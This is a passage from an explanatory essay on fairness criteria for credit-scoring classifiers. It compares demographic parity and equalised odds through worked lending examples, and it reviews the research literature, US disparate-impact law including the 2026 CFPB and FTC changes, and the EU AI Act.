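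Bargh and colleagues call a classifier "random" if its TPR equals its FPR, though it needn't involve chance, since approving everyone makes both rates 1. They advise people who check only approval rates to find out whether the base rates differ before drawing conclusions. They also conclude that if a setting requires both demographic parity and equalised odds, and the base rates differ, random selection is the only solution. That holds if both criteria must be met exactly, but a lender that can tolerate small gaps has other options.

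### How small the gap can be at a given accuracy

The identity requires each group's TPR and FPR. Zhao and Gordon proved a limit that requires only the error rates.

A group's approval rate differs from its base rate only because of mistakes. Each approved defaulter adds one to the number of approvals, and each refused repayer subtracts one. In Group A, 900 of 1,000 people would repay. The classifier refuses 90 of them and approves 40 defaulters, so it approves 900 − 90 + 40 = 850 people. The difference between a group's approval rate and its base rate therefore can't exceed the group's error rate, and it is smaller when the two kinds of mistake partly offset each other. In Group A, the difference is 0.05 and the error rate is 0.13.

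Now go from Group A's base rate to Group B's in three steps: from Group A's base rate to its approval rate, then to Group B's approval rate, then to Group B's base rate. The steps together must cover at least the distance between the two base rates, so

base-rate gap ≤ error rate of A + demographic parity difference + error rate of B.

Rearranging this gives Zhao and Gordon's bound:

error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity difference.

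If a classifier meets demographic parity exactly, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one group must have an error rate of half that gap or more. In the running example, half the gap is 0.05.

The same inequality also sets a floor under the demographic parity difference:

demographic parity difference ≥ base-rate gap − (error rate of A + error rate of B).

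The floor is the smallest demographic parity difference that a classifier with those two error rates can have. If the error rates add up to more than the base-rate gap, the right-hand side is negative and there is no floor. Unequal base rates alone therefore don't force an approval gap. For instance, approving everyone leaves no gap, and its error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 add up to three times the base-rate gap.

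Suppose instead that the error rates were 0.02 in Group A and 0.03 in Group B. The smallest possible gap would then be 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. A classifier would reach it if every mistake narrowed the gap, which means refusing 20 repayers in Group A and approving 30 defaulters in Group B, for approval rates of 0.88 and 0.83. If the classifier made the opposite mistakes, approving 20 defaulters in Group A and refusing 30 repayers in Group B, the approval rates would be 0.92 and 0.77 and the gap would be 0.15. Two classifiers with the same error rates can therefore have approval gaps that differ by a factor of three.

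The running example's error rates of 0.13 and 0.23 add up to 0.36, which is high enough that the classifier need not have a demographic parity gap. It could keep the same decisions in Group A and, in Group B, refuse 90 repayers instead of 160 and approve 140 defaulters instead of 70. It would still make 230 mistakes in Group B, but it would approve 850 people in each group. But if a bad loan costs 4.6 times as much as a refused repayer, the mistakes in Group B would cost the lender as much as refusing 728 repayers, up from 479.

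Zhao, Coston and colleagues write that the bound on error rates vanishes under equalised odds. That is too strong. Under equalised odds the approval gap is the base-rate gap times the difference between TPR and FPR, so the bound becomes

error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ base-rate gap × (1 − |TPR − FPR|).

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40, the right-hand side is 0.05. When base rates differ, it is zero only if the classifier is perfect or wrong about everyone. The paper's broader point still holds, because equalised odds, unlike demographic parity, allows a classifier to make no errors.

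### Whether real lenders come near the floor

Laufer and colleagues study a similar limit because it could matter in court. A US disparate-impact case challenges a practice for its unequal effects. A company that shows a business justification can still lose if the challenger finds an alternative that serves the same need equally well with less disparity. A lender might argue that no such alternative exists, because accurate predictions must produce unequal approval rates when base rates differ.

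Laufer and colleagues let the lender weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. They prove that an alternative with no approval gap and at least the same value to the lender exists unless the lender's classifier is already better than the best possible set of decisions with no gap. In the running example, where a bad loan costs 4.6 times as much as refusing a repayer, the best such set matches the perfect classifier's decisions except that it refuses 100 of Group A's repayers. The lender's argument would succeed only if its classifier's mistakes cost less than refusing 100 repayers, but they cost as much as refusing about 751. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the limit matters only at extremely high accuracy and is unlikely to be a sound defence in realistic settings.

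Even if an alternative exists, a lender may be unable to find it, because the calculation selects applicants by whether they will repay, which no lender knows in advance. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to reproduce those decisions. A lender has only its applicants' details, and the best trade-off between accuracy and approval gaps that it can achieve with those may be much worse. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) describes a way to estimate the best trade-off that any classifier could achieve, using each person's probability of a positive outcome instead of a yes-or-no record.

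Some evidence suggests that the gap in ordinary models can be reduced. Laufer and colleagues drew up to 100 random samples from the Adult training records, trained a model on each, and kept the model with the smallest gap on a separate set of records. On records used for neither training nor selection, this reduced the gap on average without making the predictions less useful.

Zhao and Gordon tested their own bound on the Adult data too. In their version, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a base-rate gap of 0.197. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second, called an adversary, to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation. The training penalised the first network when the adversary succeeded. A higher weight on this penalty pushes the first network harder to remove information about sex.

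| Weight on the adversary | Overall error rate | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Difference between their error rates | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

Zhao and Gordon correctly describe these results as consistent with their theory, but the results don't test the bound. The two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.275 in every row, well above the base-rate gap of 0.197, so the inequality would have held whatever the demographic parity difference was. The extra errors at higher weights must therefore have another cause, such as the limits of the inputs or of this training method.

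The trade-off was mild for most of the range. A weight of 5 reduced the demographic parity difference from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the overall error rate by less than one percentage point. Increasing the weight to 50 reduced the difference by only another 0.004 and added 3.5 percentage points to the error rate.

A perfect classifier's demographic parity difference always equals the base-rate gap, but a classifier that makes many mistakes can come close to it too. The network trained without an adversary had a difference of 0.189, close to the base-rate gap of 0.197, even though the table implies that it was wrong about roughly 19.5% of men and 8% of women. The similarity of the two gaps therefore doesn't show that the network was simply reproducing real differences in income.

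### Two ways to close the perfect classifier's gap

A lender with a perfect classifier could reach demographic parity by refusing 100 of Group A's repayers, approving 100 of Group B's defaulters, or doing some of each. The last column of this table uses the mix that minimises the equalised odds difference.

| | Refuse 100 repayers in A | Approve 100 defaulters in B | Refuse 82 repayers in A and approve 18 defaulters in B |
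|---|---|---|---|
| People approved in each group | 800 | 900 | 818 |
| TPR, A and B | 0.89, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.91, 1 |
| FPR, A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.09 |
| Error rate, A and B | 0.10, 0 | 0, 0.10 | 0.082, 0.018 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Cost to the lender, in refused repayers | 100 | 456 | 164 |

Each option involves 100 mistakes and meets Zhao and Gordon's bound exactly, because the two groups' error rates add up to the base-rate gap of 0.10. But the options' equalised odds differences are far apart. Group A has 900 repayers, so refusing 100 of them lowers its TPR only from 1 to about 0.89. Group B has 200 defaulters, so approving 100 of them raises its FPR from 0 to 0.5. Refusing Group A's repayers denies loans to 100 people who would have paid them back, while approving Group B's defaulters leaves 100 people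 with debts they can't repay.

All three options have an equalised odds difference above zero, and the identity shows how large it must be. If the approval gap is zero, the terms rearrange to

p_A(TPR_B − TPR_A) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_B − FPR_A) = (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B).

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, since the weights p_A and 1 − p_A add up to 1. A weighted average of two numbers can't be larger in size than the larger of them, and the larger of these two gaps is the equalised odds difference. So when a classifier meets demographic parity exactly,

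equalised odds difference ≥ base-rate gap × |TPR_B − FPR_B|.

Swapping the groups gives the same result, with Group A's rates on the right-hand side. For the combined option in the table, Group B's TPR exceeds its FPR by 0.91, so the minimum equalised odds difference is 0.091, which equals the option's actual difference. No classifier with the same TPR and FPR for Group B could meet demographic parity with a smaller equalised odds difference.

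Matsui Smola and Smola prove a more general inequality that covers classifiers with some approval gap remaining. For yes-or-no decisions it becomes

demographic parity difference + equalised odds difference ≥ base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|,

using the TPR and FPR of either group. A classifier that separates repayers from defaulters well must therefore have a gap of one kind or the other, but its designers have some choice about which. The total grows with both the base-rate gap and the quality of the predictions.

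They also show that a lender can lower the total to any level by ignoring some of the classifier's predictions. For example, a classifier that approves 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups satisfies equalised odds. If the lender approves a random half of all applicants regardless of the predictions and follows the classifier for the rest, the TPR rises to 0.95 and the FPR to 0.70 in both groups. Equalised odds still holds, and the approval gap falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

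Matsui Smola and Smola compared this limit with existing methods that try to remove information about group membership from a model's inputs. They used the Adult data, Californian census data on income, and records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Most of the resulting models were well short of the limit, so their gaps were larger than their predictive power required.

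Both gaps in the running example could also be smaller. The TPR exceeds the FPR by 0.50 in Group A and 0.45 in Group B, so demographic parity would require an equalised odds difference of at least 0.05, half the present figure. The lender could achieve some of that reduction with its existing scores. In the earlier example with three cutoffs, the highest cutoff approved 60% of Group A's repayers and 10% of its defaulters. If the lender applied that cutoff to a random 47% of Group A and kept its current decisions for everyone else, it would approve 76% of Group A's repayers, 26% of its defaulters and 71% of the group overall. The demographic parity difference would fall from 0.14 to zero and the equalised odds difference from 0.10 to 0.09. But the lender would refuse 216 of Group A's repayers instead of 90, and no additional applicants in Group B would get loans.

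## The case for comparing approval rates

Supporters of demographic parity accept that a perfect classifier fails it whenever base rates differ, but they see this as a reason to ask why the rates differ. In the running example, a perfect classifier approves fewer people in Group B because fewer of them would repay. Whether that is fair depends partly on why fewer would repay, which repayment records don't show.

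### Where a repayment gap can come from

A borrower who loses a job can keep paying as long as their savings last or their relatives can help. A group with less wealth will therefore default more often, even if its members are just as careful with money and lose their jobs no more often. Wealth also depends on what happened to earlier generations, since a family that couldn't get a mortgage in the 1950s had no house to leave to its children. The gap between Black and white home ownership rates in the United States was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960, according to Rouzer.

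A high interest rate can also cause a default. A five-year loan of $10,000 costs $203 a month at 8% interest and $265 at 20%. If lenders have usually charged Group B the higher rate, its members have had to pay 31% more each month, and some of them will have defaulted because of it. A model trained on their records would predict a higher risk of default for similar applicants, and a lender could then use its predictions to justify another high rate or a refusal.

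Mitchell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias in data. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is. Societal bias remains even when the data are accurate, because they reflect objectionable social structures. A lender could record every default correctly and still have data with societal bias. A perfect classifier would then perpetuate the existing inequality, because the group with less wealth would get fewer of the loans that people use to build wealth.

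This argument leaves open who should pay to correct the inequality. A lender can reply that it didn't cause the wealth gap and that governments are better placed to close it. Supporters of demographic parity can answer that credit helps sustain the gap, and that lenders helped create it by refusing to lend to whole neighbourhoods. They can accept every figure in the lender's records and still disagree with the lender about who should pay.

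### A measure that needs no outcomes

Demographic parity is also easier to measure, because it doesn't require repayment outcomes. In the running example, a real lender wouldn't know how many of the 150 people it refused in Group A or the 290 in Group B would have repaid. Group A's TPR could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1, and Group B's anywhere from 0.69 to 1. The TPR gap could therefore be as large as 0.31 in Group A's favour or 0.16 in Group B's, while the approval gap is 0.14 regardless of who would have repaid.

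But the comparison covers only people who applied. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model can meet a fairness criterion among applicants while unfairness in how people came to apply, such as discrimination in earlier screening, goes unnoticed. Suppose 200 of the 290 people refused in Group B had been discouraged from applying. The lender would then have approved 710 of 800 applicants, or 89%, above Group A's 85%, without making any more loans to Group B.

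### Two assumptions about creditworthiness

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, connect the choice between demographic parity and equalised odds to what people believe about the data. They borrow a distinction from Friedler and colleagues between the construct, which is the quality that matters for a decision, and the recorded outcome. In lending, the construct might be whether a person is truly creditworthy, and the recorded outcome might be whether they fell 90 days behind on a payment. People usually can't observe the construct directly, so they have to make an assumption to reason about it.

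One assumption, "We're All Equal", is that the construct doesn't depend on group membership, so the same share of each group is creditworthy. Another, "What You See Is What You Get", is that the recorded outcome is the construct. Yeom and Tschantz combine each with a rule against what they call disparity amplification, which occurs when

approval gap > gap between the shares of each group who are truly creditworthy.

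They then look for a test that every classifier with disparity amplification fails and every classifier that predicts true creditworthiness perfectly passes. If the groups are equally creditworthy, any approval gap is amplification, and a perfect classifier would approve the same share of each group, so this assumption supports demographic parity. If the records are right, the gap in true creditworthiness is the base-rate gap in the records. A classifier that satisfies equalised odds never has a larger approval gap than that, and a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, so this assumption supports equalised odds.

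In the running example, the perfect classifier does not amplify the difference between the groups if the records are right. If the two groups are equally creditworthy and the records understate Group B's creditworthiness, the classifier's whole approval gap of 0.10 is amplification, and an auditor who checked only equalised odds would miss it. If the groups differ in creditworthiness, requiring demographic parity would force the classifier to make mistakes.

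Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and they add a range of intermediate assumptions that depend on how biased the records are. If half of the base-rate gap in the example came from faulty records, the true gap would be 0.05. An approval gap of up to 0.05 would then be acceptable by their definition, and a larger gap would be amplification.

Their argument makes part of the dispute factual, but much depends on what "creditworthy" means. If it means likely to repay this loan on these terms, unequal wealth probably makes the groups unequally creditworthy, so it can't support the assumption that they are equal. If it means willing to repay and careful with money, equality is far more plausible, but a willing borrower with no savings may still default. A supporter of demographic parity who relies on unequal wealth therefore has to say that lenders should sometimes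 base decisions on more than the chance of repayment. A supporter who relies on faulty records doesn't have to say this, because correcting the records would also improve the lender's predictions.

### Approving the wrong people

A lender can meet demographic parity and still treat one group badly. Hardt and colleagues object that the lender could approve qualified applicants in one group and random applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. In the running example, the lender could keep its decisions in Group A and approve 850 people from Group B at random. On average, it would approve 680 repayers and 170 defaulters in Group B, compared with 810 and 40 in Group A. The approval gap would be zero, but 20% of its borrowers in Group B would default, compared with 5% in Group A.

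In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues (2012) describe a decision-maker who deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their later failures seem to justify discrimination against it. A lender that did this would lose money on every bad loan, so deliberate cases are probably rare. Carelessness is a more realistic worry. A lender told to raise its approval rate in a group it knows little about may find it cheaper to lower the cutoff than to gather better information on who in that group would repay.

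The usual reply is that an auditor need not rely on approval rates alone. The auditor can also compare default rates among approved borrowers, which the lender observes once the loans have run for long enough, and a rate of 20% in one group and 5% in the other would prompt questions. Yeom and Tschantz see all such tests as diagnostics that should lead to an investigation. They offer no algorithm for removing disparity amplification because, in their view, forcing a model to pass would treat the symptom. This reply supports using demographic parity as a warning sign, but it is a much weaker defence of making parity a requirement, because a lender under pressure to equalise approval rates has a reason to do so in the cheapest way.

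Hardt and colleagues' other objection is that demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier. Supporters of parity can reply that this classifier is perfect only at predicting recorded outcomes, and they dispute whether lenders should aim for that. They can also point out that no lender has one.

The objection is hard to answer when a group difference in the relevant quality is real and nobody thinks it unjust. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a model that predicts physical strength. Requiring it to produce equal results for women and men could make it too inaccurate to be useful. The case for demographic parity in lending therefore depends on the history behind the repayment gap. It is stronger for race in the United States than for, say, applicants aged 20 and 50, whose savings differ mostly because the older applicants have had 30 more years to save.

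### When a loan harms the borrower

Another objection is that demographic parity can leave the group it is supposed to help worse off, because extra approvals can lead to defaults, which harm the borrower as well as the lender. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled one round of lending in which borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each leave a disadvantaged group with a lower average score than under a lender that only sought profit.

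In their experiments on American credit scores, repaying added 75 points and defaulting took away 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can then expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than two thirds. The lender that required a score of 620 broke even at 82%. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying falls between the two figures. A loan would raise that person's score by about 19 points on average, but a lender seeking profit would refuse it. Pressure to approve more people from a group helps the group if it reaches applicants like this one, and harms it if it reaches people whose chance of repaying is below two thirds.

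In the running example, meeting demographic parity would harm Group B. The lowest of the three cutoffs considered earlier would add 192 borrowers from Group B, of whom 112 (58%) would repay and 80 would default. Their scores would fall by about 19 points on average. To match Group A's approval rate, the lender would need 140 of them. If it picked them at random, the average gain across all 1,000 people in Group B would fall from 37.5 points to 34.9.

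The result depends on how many applicants fall in each range, which a lender can check before it changes a cutoff. It also depends on treating the credit score as the measure of a borrower's welfare. Someone who used a loan to keep a business open for two years might be glad of it even after a default, and a 150-point drop would greatly understate the harm to someone who lost a home.

Supporters of demographic parity can also reply that the lender doesn't have to offer the same loan. Mitchell and colleagues point out that research on fairness usually reduces lending to granting or denying a loan, when a lender could also offer longer-term loans at lower interest. If high payments caused some of Group B's defaults, cheaper loans would raise its repayment rate, and the lender could approve more people without harming them. Someone would have to pay for the lower interest, though, and comparing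 approval rates doesn't help decide who should.

### Comparing applicants in similar circumstances

Conditional demographic parity is a compromise that requires equal approval rates only among applicants who are alike in some respect that everyone accepts as relevant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) call it conditional statistical parity in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. If L stands for the accepted factors, the condition is

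P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l) for every group a and every value l.

Suppose the accepted factor is income, and that the 2,000 applicants in the running example divide like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income, approved | 690 of 750 (0.92) | 230 of 250 (0.92) |
| Lower income, approved | 160 of 250 (0.64) | 480 of 750 (0.64) |
| Everyone, approved | 850 of 1,000 (0.85) | 710 of 1,000 (0.71) |

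The classifier approves 92% of higher earners and 64% of lower earners in both groups, so it meets conditional demographic parity exactly. The overall gap of 0.14 comes entirely from the groups' different incomes. If the classifier had approved only 50% of lower earners in Group B, approval rates for lower earners would have differed by 0.14 between the groups, and income couldn't have explained that gap.

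What the condition requires depends on the choice of L. If L contains no factors, the condition is ordinary demographic parity. If L is the credit score, any lender that uses a single cutoff will pass, however the score was built. If L is repayment, the condition becomes equalised odds. People who disagree about demographic parity can therefore restate much of their dispute as one about which differences between applicants a lender may consider. For example, someone who thinks past exclusion explains Group B's lower incomes will say that conditioning on income hides the problem.

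Claims about lending discrimination often take this conditional form. Rouzer states that, as of 2023, American lenders denied mortgages to applicants of colour at higher rates than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income, loan size and other factors. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than a raw gap in approval rates, but it is not conclusive, because a lender may have seen relevant information that the analysts did not have, such as an unstable work history.

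### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact is the legal idea closest to demographic parity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employment case from 1971, the US Supreme Court held that a policy can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The challenger first has to show that a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others. The court considers the company's business justification and any less discriminatory alternative only after that.

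The official commentary on Regulation B used to give the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a rule might exclude more women than men, but it would probably be lawful if income at that level was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. An approval gap could therefore begin a case, but it did not by itself make the rule unlawful. Demographic parity makes no exception for rules with a business justification, which is why Yeom and Tschantz describe it as an abstraction of the legal idea.

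Analysts often measure disparate impact with the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. It has never been a legal standard for lending, though people who test credit models often use it. Under the guidelines it is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.

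The perfect classifier in the running example would pass, with a ratio of 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89, even though it fails demographic parity. But if fewer than 72% of Group B would repay, its ratio would drop below 0.8 and it would fail. A lender whose applicants mostly repay can therefore pass easily, while a lender in a riskier market could fail with better predictions and the same base-rate gap. For example, with base rates of 0.45 and 0.35, a perfect classifier's ratio would be 0.78.

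### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender can look for an alternative by training many versions of its model with different inputs, settings or training samples. It then compares the versions on how well they serve the business and how large a gap they produce. This table compares the running example's classifier with an invented alternative, giving Group A's figure first in each pair. As before, a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

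| | Present classifier | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused | 90, 160 | 99, 96 |
| Defaulters approved | 40, 70 | 38, 84 |
| Approval rate | 0.85, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.79 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Cost to the lender, in refused repayers | 751 | 751 |

The alternative costs the lender the same and closes most of the gap, so a lender that knew about it would struggle to justify keeping the present classifier. Both classifiers pass the four-fifths rule, so checking that rule alone would miss the difference between them. Real cases are seldom so clear. An alternative that narrowed the gap might cost 1% more, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it would serve the business equally well, or how many alternatives a lender should have to try.

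The search requires information about applicants' groups, even though the resulting model doesn't use it to make decisions. Critics of disparate impact see a danger here, since a lender that changes a policy because of its racial effects is in one sense acting on race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had thrown out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance. Yeom and Tschantz cite the case as a warning against enforcing demographic parity blindly. Choosing between models before using either is different from discarding results people have already earned, but the case shows that efforts to narrow a gap can create legal risks.

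American lenders also can't reach demographic parity by giving each race or sex its own cutoff. Under Regulation B, the only protected characteristic a statistically sound credit scoring system may use is age, and it can't count against older applicants.

### American lending law since 2026

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulation, relied on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later took over the regulation and kept the statement until 2026.

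The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule that took effect in July, replaces that statement with one that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The Bureau also deleted a comment that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the effects test. On the Bureau's reading, an approval gap is no longer enough for a credit model to breach the Act, even if the lender has no business reason for the gap.

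The CFPB based the change on the wording of the statute. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to "discriminate" on certain grounds and, in the Bureau's view, contains no language about consequences. The Bureau also worried that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider race or sex when they set policies. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change. Some commenters argued that the Act does contain language about consequences, and many argued that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt complex AI models.

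The rule also stops for-profit companies from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit programme, a scheme for people who would otherwise be refused. This removes one direct way for a lender to raise a group's approval rate. Another change narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. Rouzer says the ban had kept lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised, a kind of exclusion that doesn't show up in approval rates.

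The Bureau had already told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In June, the Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the statute. The office advises the rest of the federal government on the law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the Act, had asked for its opinion.

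In its opinion, the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that some lower courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the Act, though it considers their reasoning thin, and that the Supreme Court has never decided the question. In 2018 it informally advised the CFPB that it was reasonable to read the Act as covering disparate impact. The office explains that it was then judging only whether an agency's reading was reasonable, but must now find the best reading. It also accepts that a disparity can sometimes be evidence of intentional discrimination, so approval rates keep some legal relevance even under its reading of the Act.

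The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* commits the agency to bringing no disparate impact claims in any context, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination by lenders. The FTC announced this position on 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. A footnote in the statement lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect" statistical methods. The statement also quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's criticism that supporters of disparate impact assume an institution caused a disparity that may only reflect disparities outside it. This criticism doesn't answer the argument from unequal wealth, because supporters of demographic parity can agree that the disparity began elsewhere and still object to a lender passing it on. It is a better answer to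 anyone who treats an approval gap as proof that the lender did something wrong.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in the District of Columbia on 27 May, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the Bureau's authority, and that the appointment of the Bureau's acting director makes it invalid in any case, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer describes their suit as a challenge to all three of the rule's changes, on disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose programmes.

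American lenders may still face disparate impact claims despite the agencies' decisions. Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the courts will decide what it covers. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* allows disparate impact claims. States have their own anti-discrimination laws, and the FTC notes that its statement doesn't override them. A lender that stopped measuring approval gaps because of the federal changes would therefore take a legal risk, especially with home loans.

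### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The European Union prohibits discrimination and also regulates how companies build and use credit models. Its 2024 AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Companies that develop high-risk systems must manage the risks, document the systems, design them for human oversight, and examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Lenders must assess how these systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

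The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or limit the size of any gap. A European lender could check its data for bias by comparing approval rates, error rates or both, and would have to justify its choice. The Act allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they put safeguards in place. Without such data, a lender would have to guess applicants' ethnicity to compare approval rates between ethnic groups.

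## The case for comparing error rates among repayers and defaulters

Supporters of equalised odds accept unequal approval rates that come only from differences in repayment. A lender may approve fewer people in Group B because fewer of them would repay, but the approval rate among repayers should be the same in both groups, and so should the rate among defaulters. The classifier in the running example doesn't meet this standard, because it refuses 20% of repayers in Group B and 10% in Group A.

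In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity, to avoid the faults they saw in demographic parity. Equal opportunity compares error rates only among repayers.

### Better prediction as the remedy

A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds whatever the base rates, so a lender never has to make mistakes on purpose to meet the criterion. Hardt and colleagues add that the criterion gets easier to meet as a classifier becomes more accurate. This is true when the classifier is nearly perfect. If the classifier in the running example made only ten mistakes in each group, the TPR gap could be at most 0.0125 and the FPR gap at most 0.10. But the gaps can grow while a less accurate classifier improves. If the lender learned to predict perfectly in Group A but did not improve in Group B, the equalised odds difference would rise from 0.10 to 0.35, because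 the lender would approve none of Group A's defaulters and still approve 35% of Group B's.

The lender therefore has to improve its predictions for both groups, which Hardt and colleagues count as an advantage. A lender that only seeks profit has little reason to study a small group whose repayment it predicts badly, because it can refuse most of the group and lose few customers. The group's repayers then go without loans. If the lender has to give them the same chance of a loan as other repayers, it loses money from its poor predictions, through bad loans or lost business. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker, who can invest in better data.

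Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) show how strong the incentive can be with an example in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*. A lender approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. It can predict perfectly who will repay in one group, but in the other it knows only that half the applicants will, so it gives each of them a 50% chance. It therefore approves every repayer in the first group and nobody in the second.

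Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay. A lender that breaks even when 70% of its loans are repaid loses 2.33 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it earns one unit per repaid loan, it makes 500 units from the first group by lending only to those who would repay. To meet equal opportunity while still lending to all of them, it would have to lend to everyone in the second group. It would then lose 167 units overall, so it would do better to make no loans. With perfect predictions in both groups, it would earn 1,000 units.

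Equalised odds is harsher still. The lender can't tell repayers from defaulters in the second group, so it has to approve both at the same rate there, and equalised odds then requires it to do the same in the first group. This makes its perfect predictions for the first group useless, even if the second group has only ten members. Hardt and colleagues note that the cost of predicting a group badly doesn't shrink with the group's size under equalised odds, and they see this as a much stronger incentive to improve. If improvement is impossible, the lender also has a strong incentive to stop lending.

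Garg and colleagues prove that, if scores are calibrated, better information never lowers the true positive rate or raises the false positive rate at a given approval rate. They argue that the apparent downside of fairness often comes from knowing less about some groups than others. But they acknowledge that it can be difficult or impossible to tell whether a lender has lost information about a group or the group really is harder to predict.

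American credit data suggest that lenders can solve only part of the problem. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that widely used scores predict default less well for minority and low-income consumers, with an area under the curve 7–9% lower. Advanced machine learning models showed the same pattern, so the paper attributes the gap mainly to the information in credit reports. It suggests that these groups may need more opportunities to build a credit record, which a single lender can do little about. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful. Their machine learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor data better. Both findings can be right, since a model can improve predictions for a group and still predict that group less well than others.

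### What mistakes cost applicants

Kozodoi and colleagues favour equalised odds for a different reason. Since refusing a repayer and lending to a defaulter can both harm the applicant, they want a criterion that limits both kinds of mistake. Equalised odds does this while letting approval rates differ when fewer people in one group can repay. They say equalised odds would be inadequate if applicants always preferred approval.

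Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among repayers, but there is good reason to compare them among defaulters too. The lender in the running example could meet equal opportunity by approving a random half of the people it now refuses in Group B. Its TPR in that group would rise to 0.90, but it would approve 135 defaulters there instead of 70.

The unequal costs of mistakes are a weaker argument for making each error rate equal across groups. Kozodoi and colleagues write that equalised odds accounts for these costs, but its definition doesn't include them. Equal error rates also don't mean equal harm. If a lender approved 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups, 10% of its borrowers in Group B would default, compared with 4.7% in Group A.

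### How to correct a classifier

Hardt and colleagues also devised a way to make an existing classifier satisfy equalised odds without retraining it. The lender changes some decisions at random and needs only summary statistics for each group to work out how many to change.

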